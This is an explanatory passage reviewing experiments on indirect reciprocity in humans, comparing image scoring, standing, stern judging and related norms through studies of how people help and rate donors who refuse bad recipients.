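In 2001 Manfred Milinski and three colleagues published an experiment designed to distinguish image scoring from standing. It had 23 groups, each with six participants and a seventh player secretly instructed to always refuse to help. Under both rules, a discriminator should refuse to help this player. The experimenters wanted to know how the others would then treat someone who had refused.

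Milinski reports that participants refused someone who had refused the seventh player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. Participants seemed to expect this, because those who had refused the seventh player made up for it by refusing others less. In 12 of the groups, participants were also told whom each recipient had dealt with earlier. This made no obvious difference, perhaps because everyone had already watched every encounter.

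Later experiments made it easier to check the context of a refusal. Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, had 160 people play in groups of ten for 100 rounds. Helping took 200 points from the donor and gave the recipient 250. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also look up one of those decisions to see how helpful the other person involved had been, either free or for 5 points.

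Refusals made up 62.5% of donors' requests for information when it was free and 87.5% when it cost points. Swakman and colleagues estimated that, when donors looked up a refusal, the odds of receiving help were about 16 times higher for someone who had refused a person with three refusals than for someone who had refused a person with three acts of help. That is enough to raise a 20% chance of help to 80%. When donors looked up an act of help, they favoured people who had helped the helpful, but this effect would raise a 20% chance only to 41%.

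The large effect contradicts image scoring. The small effect goes in the direction that stern judging and Staying predict, whereas simple standing predicts none. Swakman and colleagues conclude that standing probably matters more than judging in human cooperation.

But individuals differed a great deal. The most common type of player helped 4% of recipients who had refused three times and 81% of those who had helped three times, but showed no reliable response to context. These players refused bad recipients and then held the same kind of refusal against others, which is the misaligned combination of discriminating and image scoring. A substantial minority responded to context, all but one of them to the context of refusals. Few players looked only at their own record, which is what Leimar and Hammerstein had argued a self-interested image scorer should do.

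In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) studied which information people use once they have it. In their experiment, 152 students in Japan played against programmed partners. Helping took 100 points from the student and gave the recipient 300. Before each decision, the student could reveal up to four of ten facts about the recipient without losing points. Five of the ten were the recipient's recent decisions, and the other five showed how helpful the people affected by those decisions had been.

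The effect of a fact depended on what the student already knew:

- When students first saw that the recipient had refused someone, they were more willing to help if that person had a poor record.
- When they first saw that the recipient had helped someone, that person's record made no significant difference.
- When they first saw that the recipient had dealt with someone who had a poor record, it made no significant difference whether the recipient had helped or refused.

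Okada and colleagues call the last result selective inattention and regard it as evidence for the Staying norm. But simple standing predicts it too, because under that norm both helping and refusing to help a bad recipient count as good. The result also comes from only 254 decisions. Since the estimate is slightly in the direction of rewarding help, the experiment could have missed a modest tendency towards image scoring.

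The students had no financial reason to consider who the recipient was. Of the programmed donors, 60% helped anyone who had helped in at least three of the last five rounds, no matter whom they had helped, and the rest ignored the student's record. A student could therefore earn the most by helping in three of every five rounds, regardless of whom she met. If students discriminated between recipients, they were following their own sense of who deserved help or their expectations of what others would reward.

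People may need practice to use more complex information. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Gong and Yang, 2019), participants played a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and could look up a partner's history, including how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Scores based on standing and on judging both affected cooperation, and participants learned to use the judging score as they gained experience. Gong and Yang classify 31.7% of behaviour as depending on this higher-order information. Cooperation improved significantly less when participants could see only what their partners had done.

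A 2009 experiment by Aljaž Ule and colleagues points to a similar mix. According to Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, conditional cooperators in that experiment who relied only on what the recipient had done were about twice as common as those who also considered the context. Such a mix may be stable. *The Evolution of Morals Under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) proposes a model in which people with different moral judgements coexist, and more than 75% of the study's laboratory participants played strategies that the model predicts. Cooperation in the model still requires some people who use second-order information.

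### How do people rate a justified refusal?

Whether someone receives help is an indirect measure of approval, since a donor may help someone she disapproves of. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) used ratings instead. It reports three experiments with 200 people each, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing service. The three scenarios involved covering a colleague's night shift in a restaurant, giving a neighbour personal advice, and playing a giving game like the donation game.

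Participants rated the donor on three statements, such as whether the donor was reliable, which gave a total between 3 and 15. A neutral rating is therefore 9. The median ratings, calculated from the paper's regression estimates, were:

| What the donor did | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
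| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The median rating for a justified refusal was exactly neutral in all three experiments. The middle half of the ratings lay between 9 and 11 for the night shift, 9 and 10 for the advice, and 8 and 10 for the game, so the neutral median did not come from a split between people who approved and people who condemned. A mixture of image scorers and followers of simple standing would have produced ratings with two peaks.

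None of the four rules fits these results. Participants rated refusing to help a bad recipient above refusing to help a good one, which contradicts image scoring. But they rated refusing a bad recipient below helping one, which only image scoring predicts. Stern judging fits worst, because participants rated helping the bad almost as highly as helping the good.

According to Tateishi and Imada, an earlier study, by Rie Mashima and Nobuyuki Takahashi in 2008, found more approval of justified refusals, which participants rated positively. The participants also thought it more generous to help a bad recipient than a good one, but more socially appropriate to help a good one. People's answers can therefore depend on whether they are asked about the donor's character or about what donors ought to do.

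Tateishi and Imada ran a larger test of the giving game, with 604 participants in Japan who each rated 16 donors from 0 to 100. Participants rated refusing a bad recipient about 16 points higher than refusing a good one, but still only as neutral. They rated helping a good recipient about 4 points higher than helping a bad one, a small difference in the direction of stern judging.

### A reputation that doesn't change

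A neutral rating could mean that the donor's reputation becomes neutral or that it stays as it was. The 2020 experiments don't show which, because their scenarios didn't specify the donor's earlier reputation. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) therefore varied it in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*. They collected 1,850 responses to 18 versions of the night-shift scenario, in which the donor and the recipient could each have a good, neutral or bad reputation.

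Helping moved the donor up one level and refusing moved her down one, unless she was already at the end of the scale. But refusing a bad recipient left her level unchanged, whether it was good, neutral or bad. This matches the Staying norm for refusals but not for help, because participants also gave credit for helping bad recipients.

With only two levels, good and bad, the pattern is the assessment rule of L1, so the reward condition holds when a good donor refuses a bad recipient. Whether the whole norm is aligned depends on what people think a bad donor should do towards a bad recipient. If she should help, the norm is L1 and is aligned. If she should refuse, it is the misaligned variant of L1 that also did well in Murase and Hilbe's simulations of divided populations. The ratings measure only how people judge, so we can't use them to determine which of the two norms people hold.

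Yamamoto and colleagues also used a model to test whether their three-level rule can sustain cooperation, with b = 3 and c = 1. When 2% of attempts to help failed and new strategies entered at a rate of 2%, people who refused only bad recipients took over, and nearly everyone cooperated. When 5% of attempts failed and new strategies entered at a rate of 1%, most people ended up helping only recipients with neutral reputations, and about a third of encounters ended in help. So cooperation can evolve without people praising justified refusals, but only under some conditions, and the model leaves out mistakes in judgement.

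### Why is approval so weak?

Limited memory is one possible reason. Milinski notes that under standing, a single missing fact can make a refusal impossible to judge, whereas someone with an image score of +15 keeps a positive score even if observers miss a few of her acts. He suggests that people prefer image scoring because standing has failed too often. This may explain why players who had to follow 16 rounds among seven people simply counted refusals.

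A lack of information doesn't explain the neutral ratings, because the scenarios gave participants all the relevant facts, and Tateishi and Imada corrected anyone who misread them before they could continue. They also expected people to save mental effort by paying less attention to context when judging members of another group. They found this difference for donors who helped but not for donors who refused.

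The cost of information is a similarly limited explanation. Swakman's players made fewer requests for information when each one cost 5 points, even though this was a fortieth of the cost of helping. They also concentrated their requests on refusals, where the context affected their decisions most. Even free information takes attention, and Okada's students looked up whom a recipient had dealt with in fewer than 30% of the cases where they already knew what the recipient had done. But in the rating experiments, nobody had to pay or search for information.

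People may instead dislike punishers. Milinski reports that people gain reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, even when the punishment is justified. Yamamoto and colleagues likewise attribute the neutral ratings in 2025 to a reluctance to morally approve of punitive behaviour. Refusing to help is not quite the same as punishing, because a punisher usually gives up money to harm someone, while a person who refuses to help keeps her money.

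When Ana refuses to help someone bad, her motive is unclear because she also benefits from refusing. Suppose a third of people are unconditional cooperators, a third are discriminators and a third are unconditional defectors, and Cleo wants to know whether Ana would help someone good. Before Cleo sees Ana act, the chance is two thirds. If Ana helps anyone, it rises to one. If she refuses a good recipient, it falls to zero, because only a defector would do that. But if she refuses a bad recipient, it falls only to one half, because she could be a discriminator or a defector.

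Cleo's conclusions match the ratings well. She thinks highly of anyone who helps and badly of anyone who refuses to help a good person, but learns little about someone who refuses to help a bad one. The scenarios don't explain why the donor refuses. In one from 2025, Alice has plenty of time to take Bob's shift but declines, and participants don't learn whether this was because he rarely covers for anyone else. Participants also rate how reliable and likeable the donor is, which invites them to judge character.

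Uncertainty about motives therefore explains the neutral ratings better than memory or cost does, but no experiment has separated it from a dislike of punishers. Telling participants why the donor refused would help separate the two. If participants still gave a neutral rating to someone who refused on principle, uncertainty couldn't be the reason. Yamamoto and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a neutral rating means "don't know" or a deliberate decision not to judge.

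### Judgement and conduct in the same people

The experiments with real payoffs recorded whom people helped, while those with scenarios mostly recorded how people rated others. Mashima and Takahashi also asked participants whether they would cooperate with the donor. Participants were more willing to cooperate with a donor who had helped a good recipient than with one who had helped a bad recipient, which matched their ratings of social appropriateness. Tateishi and Imada also asked for both ratings and choices, but the answers about refusals conflicted. Participants rated donors who had refused a bad recipient more highly than donors who had refused a good one. But when asked whom they would donate to, they favoured those who had refused a good recipient (with odds about three times as high), which none of the four rules predicts.

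Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation. They suggest that participants may have disliked recipients who had donated all five times, since earlier research found that Japanese participants liked extreme altruists less than moderate ones. That dislike might make people lenient towards someone who refused to help such a recipient. But participants also preferred to donate to people who had helped these recipients, and dislike wouldn't explain that preference. The choices were hypothetical and the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating with real money.

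It also needs repeating outside Japan. Yamamoto and colleagues collected both sets of ratings through a Japanese crowdsourcing service, and they warn that the pattern they found in 2025 may partly reflect Japanese values. Swakman's players, at two Dutch universities, strongly rewarded justified refusals, but they chose whom to help and never rated anyone. The difference in results could come from culture, method or both.

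None of these studies tracks both how people judge others and how they act over repeated encounters. To test alignment directly, the same players would have to both act as donors and rate other donors over many rounds, with real payoffs. Researchers could then check whether each player approves when others refuse help in the situations where she refuses it. They could also see whether players who have lost their good reputation try to recover it by helping everyone, as L1 prescribes, or keep refusing to help the bad.
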